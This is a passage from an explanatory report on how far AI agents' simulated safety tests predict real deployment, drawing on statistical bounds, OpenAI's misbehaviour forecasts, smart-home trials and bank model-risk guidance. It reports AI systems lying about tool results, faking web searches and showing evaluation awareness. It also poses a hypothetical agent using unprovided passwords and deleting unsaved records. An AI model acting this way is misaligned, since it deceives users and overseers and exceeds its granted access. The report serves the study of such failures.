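Relative entropy is zero when the simulator matches reality exactly, and it rises steeply when something rare in the simulator is common in reality. Glasserman and Xu use it to measure how wrong a bank's risk estimate could be. They take the bank's model as a baseline, consider every alternative model whose relative entropy from it is at most a radius $\eta$, and find the one with the highest risk.

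An evaluator can find this worst case without any new runs. One gives extra weight to the simulated runs that ended in harm, rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and increases the extra weight until the relative entropy reaches $\eta$. If the only question is whether harm occurred, the worst case depends on just two numbers, $\eta$ and the simulated harm rate $p$. The highest possible real rate $q$ is the solution above $p$ of

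$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \eta$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the solution is about 0.0038. The first term is then about 0.0137 and the second about −0.0037, so they add up to 0.01. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 on the copy is therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 4 in 1,000 on the live site.

| Radius $\eta$ | Highest real harm rate if the simulated rate is 0.0001 | Multiple of the simulated rate |
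|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0038 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 226 |

This is much less pessimistic than the bound from total variation distance. A relative entropy of 0.01 is compatible with a total variation distance of up to about 0.07, and if we knew only that distance, the harm rate could be as high as 7%.

Relative entropy achieves this by ruling out events that could never happen on the copy. If such an event can happen on the live site, the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ is infinite, and so is the relative entropy, so no radius, however large, includes the real site. A copy with no live passwords has this fault. For the same reason, an evaluator who puts the observed rate of zero into the formula will get a worst case of zero for every $\eta$, because giving harmless runs more weight cannot make them harmful. The example therefore has to use 0.0001, the upper limit from 30,000 clean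 runs. The method suits events that the simulator includes but makes too rare, and a safety case needs some other defence against events that the simulator leaves out.

*Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) extends Glasserman and Xu's method to multi-step processes whose loss may depend on the whole sequence of events. An agent's job is a process of this kind. Relative entropy adds up over the steps, so a radius of 0.01 for a 200-step job allows an average of 0.00005 per step.

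The company could also calculate how large $\eta$ can be before its claim fails. If the estimated risk is 1 in 10,000, the worst case reaches 1 in 1,000 when $\eta$ is about 0.0014. Ordinary differences can exceed that. If 5% of the requests on the copy are in Chinese and 7% on the live site, the relative entropy is already at least 0.0038. The company can reweight its tests to correct for differences it knows about, and reserve $\eta$ for those it doesn't.

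Simulator runs can't show how large those are. Two companies could test the same agent on identical copies of a booking website, even though only one of them has live passwords in its real files. Their logs would look the same after 30,000 runs or 30 million, but their values of $\eta$ would differ greatly. Someone has to compare the copy with the real setting, for instance through paired trials, and even then the evidence may come in slowly. A situation that arises in one live job in 1,000 and one simulated job in a million contributes about 0.006 to the relative entropy, four times as much as the company's claim allows. After 500 live jobs, there is still a 61% chance that it has never come up in one.

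## How well do results in simulation predict what happens in deployment?

One way to test how far a simulation can be trusted is to record the agent's failure rate in it as a forecast, then compare that with the failure rate after deployment. Developers have published few such comparisons. This section describes two from 2026, one covering more than a million chat conversations and the other a few hundred light switches monitored by camera.

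### Forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT

OpenAI's deployment simulation is mainly meant to forecast how often a new system will misbehave after release, though it also reduces evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations and have the unreleased system write the next reply in each. An AI grader checks these replies for a fixed list of misbehaviours, and the share of replies showing each misbehaviour is its forecast rate. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new system's real replies.

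The data consisted of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The list had 20 behaviours, from extremist content to lying about tool results. The sample left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and began looking at the real rates the next day. They therefore made the final forecasts after the release but before seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing their method with,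 both of which had made the method look better.

OpenAI's older tests use "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier systems misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses concern extremism, where those tests produced no failures in any release and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 against 7 out of 10.

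The forecasts also correlated at 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. That figure is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate strongly with the real rates. The simplest such forecast is that the rates will not change. The published rates for GPT-5.4 make it possible to compare that forecast with the original ones.

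| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Simulation | GPT-5.2's real rates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Largest error | 21-fold | 5-fold |
| Behaviours for which it was the better forecast | 11 | 9 |

The registered statistical test agrees with the table, showing no overall gain over assuming last time's rates ($p = 0.66$, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). The simulation predicted rates better than the older tests did ($p = 0.047$), but Williams and colleagues say that, because of the late corrections, this result should not count as confirmation.

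Simulation is more useful for forecasting how often a behaviour occurs when its rate changes between releases. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207. A forecast based on the previous release's rate would have missed this threefold rise. The simulation was more accurate than that baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

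Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change. Calculator hacking, the fake web searches behind the 21-fold error, occurred in 11 of every 100,000 of GPT-5.2's replies. The simulation forecast a fall, but the real rate more than tripled. A forecast that a behaviour will become much more common is a good reason to investigate before release. Forecasts of a decline deserve less trust, especially since the simulation underestimated the rates of 12 of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4.

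### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new system send it different requests. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2's users, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it continues conversations from its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the real rate. The ratio of forecast to truth then splits into two factors:

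$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

The two factors can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck. For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, and they have since fixed this.

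OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this good news, since software is easier to correct than users' habits. It also suggests that, before a release, every developer could run the system already in use on its own recent conversations and check whether the simulation reproduces the rates already measured. A large discrepancy reveals a fault in the environment while there is still time to fix it.

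Traffic may matter more in future. Within a single release, the rates often varied more from week to week than from one release to the next, which is a reason to use the most recent conversations available. The study also covers only a series of fairly similar chat systems. If a new release can do things the old one could not, people will ask for things that don't appear in any old conversation.

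For agents with tools, OpenAI also simulates the tool results, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm OpenAI is trying to forecast. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. If the new agent repeats a command from the original session, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any error message. The records help less when the agent departs from the original session, as it may well do when it is about to do something unusual and harmful.

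When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding sessions, its misbehaviour rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misbehaviour in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not report GPT-5.5's rates after release, so the method has not yet been shown to predict misbehaviour rates in advance for agents with tools.

Making the simulation more realistic would not let the method detect very rare events. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for would have to be more common to be detected. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times, which for 700,000 conversations corresponds to a rate of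 about 1 in 35,000. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, but this would not help with failures that no old conversation could trigger.

OpenAI was assessing its own products. It chose the behaviours, built the graders and owns the conversations. Public registration and the candid report of failures make the results more credible, but outsiders can run only a weaker version of the study. When 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced the recent private ones, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the simulation picked the better-behaved of two systems 64% of the time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method among the measurements the company was still using in December.

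### A smart home with a camera

Forecasts of overall rates do not show whether any particular pass in simulation would have been a pass in reality. To find out, someone has to run the same trial in both places. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, did this for agents that control smart homes, in a study led from Imperial College London. They define *false clearance risk* as

$$\Pr(\text{fails in the real setting} \mid \text{passes in the simulator})$$

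This is a better measure for a safety case than overall accuracy, because the case relies on the passes. But a simulator that passes almost nothing will have few false clearances, so the researchers also report how many trials passed and how many ended without a verdict, for instance because the camera could not see well enough.

The main experiment used SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator, and real lights in an occupied home. A fixed script switched a light on or off and checked the result after a set delay, sometimes as short as a twentieth of a second. The researchers monitored the light with a camera, but only after confirming that it could distinguish on from off in that day's conditions. All 240 trials passed in the simulator. In the real home, the number of failures depended on what the researchers counted as success.

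| What had to be right | Failures in 240 trials | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, as reported by the software | 240 | 100% |
| The light's state at the check, as reported by the software | 20 | 8.3% |
| The light's state at the check, as recorded by the camera | 42 | 17.5% |
| The light's state once it had settled | 0 | 0% |

In each of the camera's 42 failures, a light had not yet gone out. The failures lasted less than a second and harmed nobody. The same kind of error could do harm if an agent acts on what it has just checked. Suppose the coding agent starts a backup of the booking website, checks that it has worked, and deletes the old records. If backups finish instantly on the copy but take a minute on the live site, the agent could pass every test and still delete records it has not saved. Waiting helps, but it can be hard to know how long. A television in the same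 home kept reporting the wrong state for more than two and a half minutes after someone switched it on.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether false clearances are predictable. They used earlier trials to estimate the risk for each combination of property, action and type of set-up as $(k + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$, where $k$ of $n$ passes had turned out to be false. They then froze this risk profile and five simpler predictors, and tried them on a set-up they had never measured with real devices, in which a door sensor switches on a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the test covers only the last part of the gap between simulation and reality.

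They scored the predictors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast risk $r_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Predictor | First round (36 trials, 3 sessions) | Second round (96 trials, 8 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass (always forecast a 1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
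| Past failure rate for the set-up and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| The risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| A table of each device's response times | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The profile beat the predictor based on set-up and delay in all eleven sessions, but in the second round it lost to the table of response times in seven sessions out of eight. The researchers had used curtains to control the light in that round, and they suggest that memorising each device works best when conditions stay the same, while the profile should cope better with change. The first round, under natural light, fits this idea but is too small to settle it. The second round is also weaker evidence than its reported $p$-value of 0.0039 suggests. That figure is the chance of eight heads in a row, which assumes eight independent tests, but six of the eight sessions produced the same pattern of passes and failures across their twelve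 trials. Still, trusting the simulated pass was the worst choice in both rounds, and a company that can time its real systems should probably do that before building a more sophisticated predictor.

Adding a second simulator, S5-HES, did not help. Its clock moves in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not produce a verdict at the shortest delay. In the other 120 of the 160 trials used in this comparison, its verdict always matched SimuHome's, and both simulators passed the 21 of these in which the camera recorded a failure. Requiring a pass from both lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it left a quarter of the trials without a verdict.

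The prediction test covered just one home, one set-up and 132 trials, and the only devices at risk were lights. At two other sites, an office and a second home, the software reports a change only after the device has confirmed it. The researchers found no false clearances in those reports, but the cameras there were too slow to check for brief failures.

Most of the trials also used fixed scripts instead of an agent making its own choices. One live agent showed the same pattern as the scripts, with 12 brief failures in 32 trials and none after the lights had settled. Another live agent matched the planned actions in only 23 of 32 trials. Evaluators learn little about the simulator from a trial in which the agent acts differently in the two settings, so an agent that behaves inconsistently is hard to assess this way.

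### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Paired trials can also correct a simulator's estimate. The method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientists who have many machine-made predictions and few real measurements. Let $f$ be the result of a job on the copy and $Y$ its result on the live site, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With $N$ jobs on the copy alone and $n$ jobs in both places, the estimate of the real failure rate is

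$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

and the 95% interval around it is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

Suppose the company wants to know how often its agent leaves a job unfinished. The agent does 20,000 jobs on the copy and leaves 10% unfinished. It then does another 200 jobs on both the copy and the live site. It finishes 14 of them only on the copy and 4 only on the live site. The correction is $(14-4)/200$, or 5 percentage points, so the estimate is 15%, give or take 4.1 points. The 200 live results alone would give 15%, give or take 4.9 points. To match the narrower interval without the copy, the company would need about 290 live jobs.

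More simulation cannot narrow the interval much, because with 20,000 jobs on the copy the second term under the square root is already negligible, and the first depends only on the pairs. The copy must also predict the results of individual jobs well. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when real results are scarce, the predictions narrow the interval only if $2\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)$ is greater than $\operatorname{Var}(f)$. If $Y$ and $f$ are equally variable, this requires a correlation between them above 0.5.

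In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen objects. They used 60 paired trials and several hundred or more simulated ones.

| Robot's control policy and task | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | Over 25% |
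| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows use the same robot and simulator. Leaving out the hardest starting position removed all the benefit, because the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. High correlations between average scores are easier to achieve. The robot company X Square Robot claims a correlation of 0.84 for its own simulator in the *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). That is useful for comparing robots, but the correction requires individual trials to turn out alike in simulation and in reality.

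Song and colleagues list two requirements that a company could easily violate. First, the paired jobs must come from the same population as the rest, so the company should choose them at random. If it picks only jobs that seem safe to run on the live site, it will leave out the ones most likely to involve a live password. Second, the predictions must be independent of the pairs. If engineers use the 200 pairs to improve the copy, they need new pairs to correct its predictions, or the interval will be too narrow.

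For rare harms the method runs out. Suppose the agent does the 200 paired jobs without wrongly deleting anything in either place. Every difference is zero, so the estimated variance of the differences is zero too, and the formula above treats the correction as exact. Badithela and colleagues avoid this trap by using intervals that are valid for small samples. A simpler way to see the real uncertainty is to note that a deletion on the live site either also happens on the copy or is a false clearance, so

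$$\Pr(Y=1) \le \Pr(f=1) + \Pr(f=0,\ Y=1)$$

By the rule of three, 30,000 clean runs on the copy show that the first term is below 0.01%, but 200 pairs with no false clearance show only that the second is below $3/200$, or 1.5%. The company would need more than 3,000 clean pairs to support its claim of fewer than one wrongful deletion in 1,000 jobs. But 3,000 clean jobs on the live site would support the claim without a copy.

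Paired trials cannot turn a clean record in simulation into strong evidence about a harm that has never occurred in the pairs. They are more useful if the company compares something more common than deletion, such as how often the agent tries a password that nobody gave it. The company could then estimate the rate of attempts quite precisely, though it would still need an argument about how many attempts end in a deletion.

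### When the simulator is itself a learned system

An engineer can usually inspect and correct a conventional simulator. A learned simulator, such as an AI system that generates video of the road as a simulated car drives, is much harder to inspect. It learns from recordings of human drivers, so it is least reliable for actions that people rarely take, which are often the ones a safety test is meant to check. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes increasing levels of evidence that such a simulator should meet before anyone relies on its results.

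| Level | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The simulated world looks realistic |
| L1 | It responds differently to different actions |
| L2 | Its responses are accurate within stated conditions and for a stated time, and it refuses to give a verdict outside them |
| L3 | Evaluators can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the system under test |
| L4 | Within the stated conditions, good results in simulation go with good results in reality |

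The researchers tested two driving simulators, Vista and Epona, at the lower levels, using 400 clips for each. Vista's video was more realistic by the standard measure (151 against 159, where lower is better). But Vista's car made the manoeuvre it was told to make only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona's and 12.5% by chance. On average, Vista's car stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2. Choosing the more realistic-looking simulator would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for testing. Two simulators are too few to establish how often this happens, and the researchers generated the two sets of clips in slightly different ways. Neither simulator got further than part of L2.

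Oefinger and colleagues present the ladder as a first proposal and have not tested whether its levels are sufficient or correctly ordered. L4 looks too weak for a safety case, because a simulator can correlate well with reality overall and still miss a rare, serious failure. False clearance risk would be a better test than correlation at the top of the ladder.

The lower levels apply quite naturally to AI systems that imitate an agent's tools. OpenAI's finding that a judge could not tell simulated sessions from real ones is evidence for L0. The match between GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is closer to evidence for L4, at least for common behaviours. L2 may be the most useful level for a developer to work on. If an agent tries a token that appears in none of the simulator's records, the simulator may invent a harmless error message, and the agent will pass. A simulator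 that met L2 would stop the run at that point, and the evaluators would record no verdict.

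## How do banks manage the risk that a model is wrong?

A comparison between a simulator and reality helps only if someone acts on the result. Banks have long worked under official guidance on this, because so many of their decisions depend on calculations that can be wrong. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value investments, measure risk, manage clients' assets and work out how much capital they need. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.)

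Model risk is the potential for harm when a bank bases decisions on a model that is wrong or misused. The model may be wrong because of bad data, a coding error or a poor theory. Misuse means applying a sound model to something it was not designed for. Banks do this deliberately when they use an existing model for a new product, and unintentionally when their customers change. A company runs a similar risk when it uses an AI agent's clean record in a sandbox to support a claim about its live site.

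Model-risk guidance for banks mainly covers harm to the bank itself. In 2011 the regulators listed financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), mentions only "adverse financial consequences". A safety case for an AI agent has to cover more, because the agent may hurt people who have no connection with the company that runs it.

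### Preparing a credit model for use

Suppose a bank makes personal loans of $10,000 and wants to estimate the probability $p$ that an applicant will default within a year. A common type of credit model is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3$$

where $x_1$ is the applicant's debt relative to income, $x_2$ the number of recent missed payments and $x_3$ the years in the current job. The bank's analysts choose the weights $b$ to fit past loans. An applicant with $z = -3.9$ has a 2% chance of default. If $b_2$ is 0.7, one more missed payment raises that to 3.9%.

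The bank loses about 60% of a loan when a borrower defaults, so it expects to lose $120 on a loan with a 2% risk of default. If the true risk is 3%, the expected loss is $180. Over 40,000 loans, the bank would underestimate its expected losses by $2.4 million.

Before the bank lends anything, it enters the credit model in an *inventory*, a list of all the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. In 2011 the regulators suggested recording each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, owner, validation dates and how long it should stay valid. The credit model's entry might restrict it to applicants with a salary. A list for the whole bank also shows which models depend on each other. If the bank uses the same default estimates to set its reserves, estimates that are too low will lead it both to lend too much and to set aside too little.

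The bank then ranks the credit model by *materiality*, which under the 2026 guidance depends on exposure (how much business the estimates affect) and purpose. The credit model controls $400 million of lending, so it ranks high. The agencies treat complexity and weak data separately, as part of a model's "inherent risk", so a three-variable formula can need more scrutiny than an elaborate forecast that nobody acts on. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than keep it on the list and watch for changes in its use.

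The analysts also document their assumptions, in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the credit model to understand how it works and where it may fail. One assumption is that next year's borrowers will resemble past ones. Another concerns applicants the bank turned down. They have no repayment record with the bank, so the analysts have to make an assumption about whether they would have repaid, or restrict the credit model to people like those who got loans.

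Validation usually comes next, before the model is first used. Suppose the validators notice that all the past borrowers applied at a branch, but the bank now plans to accept applications through a price-comparison website too. It has no data on how website applicants repay. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that finds significant deficiencies should not use the model, or should use it only "under very tight constraints", until it has resolved them. If data are too scarce for proper validation, the bank should tell users and senior managers about this and compensate with other controls.

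The bank might therefore allow only 1,000 loans through the website in the first year. If one in five of those borrowers defaulted, ten times the forecast rate, the bank would lose $1.2 million. The cap limits the loss however wrong the credit model is about these applicants, so the bank doesn't need to know in advance how large the error is.

The 2026 guidance also allows banks to use a model before validation is complete, for instance when there is an urgent business need. The agencies again recommend limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. "Urgent business need" is a looser condition than a shortage of data, because a bank that wants to launch a product can nearly always claim urgency.

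### The three parts of validation

Both versions of the guidance divide validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

*Conceptual soundness* concerns the model's design and the evidence behind it. Validators ask whether the theory makes sense, whether the data represent the people the bank will lend to, and how the estimates compare with those of other approaches. They also test how the estimates respond to small changes in the inputs. If one more missed payment nearly doubles the estimated risk, past loans should show a similar difference. The credit model is probably unstable if a 1% change in income has the same effect. The validators found the website problem at this stage by comparing the data with the model's intended use, without needing to observe any defaults.

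*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the bank starts lending. Staff check that the data still arrive correctly and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also study *overrides*, cases where a loan officer rejects the credit model's recommendation. The regulators wrote in 2011 that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, often mean a model needs revision. For example, if loan officers keep turning down website applicants whom the credit model would accept, and those applicants later default on loans elsewhere, the officers are recognizing a risk that the model misses.

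Banks can also monitor a model by *benchmarking* it, which means comparing it with another model or data source. Suppose a credit bureau's score implies a 5% default rate for website applicants, while the bank's model predicts 2%. The bank should investigate the difference, though its model may still be right, because the bureau's score is also only a prediction. The regulators also warned that agreement between the two can give false comfort.

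*Outcomes analysis* compares estimates with what happened. Backtesting is the form that uses forecasts for a period whose data played no part in building the model. After a year, the bank has these results:

| Where the borrower applied | Loans | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 4,000 | 80 | 82 |
| Website | 1,000 | 20 | 68 |
| Total | 5,000 | 100 | 150 |

Raising every estimate by half to match the total would be a mistake, because the forecast for branch customers would rise to 120 defaults, when 82 occurred, and the forecast for website customers would still be too low at 30. Backtesting is meant to find out whether a discrepancy comes from a missing factor, another design flaw or chance. Here the analysts should add the application route to the credit model, then run the old and new versions side by side on later loans and replace the old one only if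 the new one predicts better.

A one-year forecast takes a year to backtest, so the regulators recommended supplementing backtests with early-warning measures, such as the number of borrowers who miss their first payment.

Many banks buy models from vendors, who may keep the code secret. Banks should still validate their own use of these models, relying more on testing how the outputs respond to changed inputs and comparing the outputs with benchmarks and the bank's own results. Similarly, a company that buys access to an AI agent usually can't inspect the agent's internals, but it can find out how its copy of the booking website differs from the live one.

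### Effective challenge

The validators' discovery about the website helps the bank only if the lending department can't ignore it. *Effective challenge* is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. In the example, the validators must know enough about credit data to spot the problem, have pay that doesn't depend on the launch date, and have the authority to impose the cap.

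A bank can't rely on the people who use a model to find its errors because, as the regulators explained in 2011, users are less likely to question results that benefit them. A lending manager with a sales target will soon complain if the credit model rejects good customers, but has less reason to complain when it accepts bad ones. Developers are an important source of information about their own work, but they shouldn't be the bank's only source.

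Validators' standing is harder to judge than their expertise, since they can have authority on paper that they never use. The 2011 guidance suggests looking for cases where validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. Internal auditors also check the validation process, including whether validation happened on time and whether the validators had good reason to report problems.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

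Bankers call the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) SR 11-7, after the number of the letter that introduced it. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is shorter and less specific.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | People with no stake in the result should generally do the validation, and an independent party should review any part that developers do | Challengers need enough independence to stay objective, but the quality of validation depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure" |
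| Benchmarking | A standard part of ongoing monitoring | One possible way to assess conceptual soundness |
| Conservatism | Useful if the bank can define and measure it, but no substitute for improving the model | No general advice; "overlays" (adjustments to the output) are one response to poor performance |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year, with full validation at a fixed interval as good practice | Varies with the model's purpose, method, changes and data |
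| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The change on independence is smaller than it looks. SR 11-7 already described independence as a means of getting the incentives right, to be judged "by actions and outcomes", and SR 26-2 still mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators. But it is easier for an examiner to check for a separate reporting line than to judge rigour. A bank that merges its validators into the development team can now more easily argue that their work is as good as before.

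The annual review was also less demanding than its reputation, since it could simply confirm that earlier validation was still adequate. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, cites a 2025 clarification that community banks were never required to validate their models every year. Still, a fixed review date forces a bank to look at a model even when it seems to be working. AISI might have revisited its judgement about open internet access sooner if its procedures had set such a date.

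The loss of the advice on conservatism matters more for safety cases. SR 11-7 warned that an extreme value from a model's own distribution may not be conservative if the distribution is wrong. In the credit example, the model forecast 20 defaults among website customers. A manager who planned for the model's estimate of the worst year in twenty would have allowed for about 28, but there were 68. The bound from 30,000 clean sandbox runs has the same weakness.

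The agencies also changed the status of the guidance. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Under a footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. To intervene, examiners therefore have to show more than a missing validation report. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules.

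Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the case for these changes. SR 11-7 led banks to spend heavily on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and industry feedback and recent OCC comments indicated that the guidance was being applied more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. The complaint is reasonable, because validators at a small bank who spend their time renewing paperwork for minor spreadsheets have less time for the credit model that controls most of its lending. The materiality ranking addresses that problem directly. It is less clear why the agencies also had to rule out criticism of large banks, whose models can do far more damage.

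### Generative and agentic AI

The most disputed part of SR 26-2 is a footnote that excludes generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, including a machine-learning version of the credit model. The agencies say a bank's ordinary risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance excludes.

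In a comment to the White House's science office, the Consumer Bankers Association asked regulators to clarify how the model-risk guidance then in force applied to AI, and said that its principles should apply when banks adopt AI (CBA (2025)). American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out the risks of AI, and especially of agents, on their own. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks must face the risks anyway.

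Novelty is a weak reason for the exclusion, because the agencies themselves say that risk increases with complexity and with the number of assumptions. A stronger reason is that the guidance was written for calculations that produce numerical estimates, and a bank can't backtest an agent that moves money or answers customers as it would a default forecast. But this reason doesn't apply to an environment model that estimates an agent's failure rate, because the bank can compare that number with what happens after deployment. So the methods in SR 26-2 may suit the environment model better than the agent, although an environment model that runs on generative AI, like OpenAI's simulated tools, would presumably fall under the exclusion.

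In its April bulletin, the OCC promised that a request for information would come "in the near future", covering model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The bulletin gave no date or questions, and it is not clear whether the agencies have issued the request.

By June, supervisors had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the agencies' approach to agents.

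On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general.) The OCC suggests classifying an AI system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced system that only drafts internal documents. This approach suits agents better than SR 26-2, whose definition of a model leaves out software that merely follows fixed rules.

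Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what a bank might record before it deploys an agent, including the agent's purpose, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take and when a person must step in. A bank might also consider whether the agent's actions are reversible, and monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Writing such a record for the PocketOS agent might have prompted someone to ask which systems its tokens could access.

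The framework's guidance on validation is still tentative. The OCC says that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for AI, and that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to each use. Examiners have better questions to ask than they had in April, but the framework, like SR 26-2, creates no enforceable requirements, so a bank can still decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

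### The UK and Canada

The UK and Canada did not exclude AI from their model-risk guidance. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Independent validation is one of its five principles, and each bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Its definition of a model includes models with qualitative outputs, so it comes closer to covering systems that produce text. When banks rate the complexity of newer techniques, they may consider how well the results can be explained and whether the data or design could introduce bias.

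Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Institutions have more than a year and a half from publication to find the AI they already use and add it to their inventories.

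The UK's SS1/23 and Canada's E-23 both cover AI, so the pace of change in AI did not force US regulators to leave it out of their guidance. But SS1/23 and E-23 set out principles, and a bank that adds an agent to its model inventory still has to decide what would count as validating it.

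## How do banks measure model error and make it costly?

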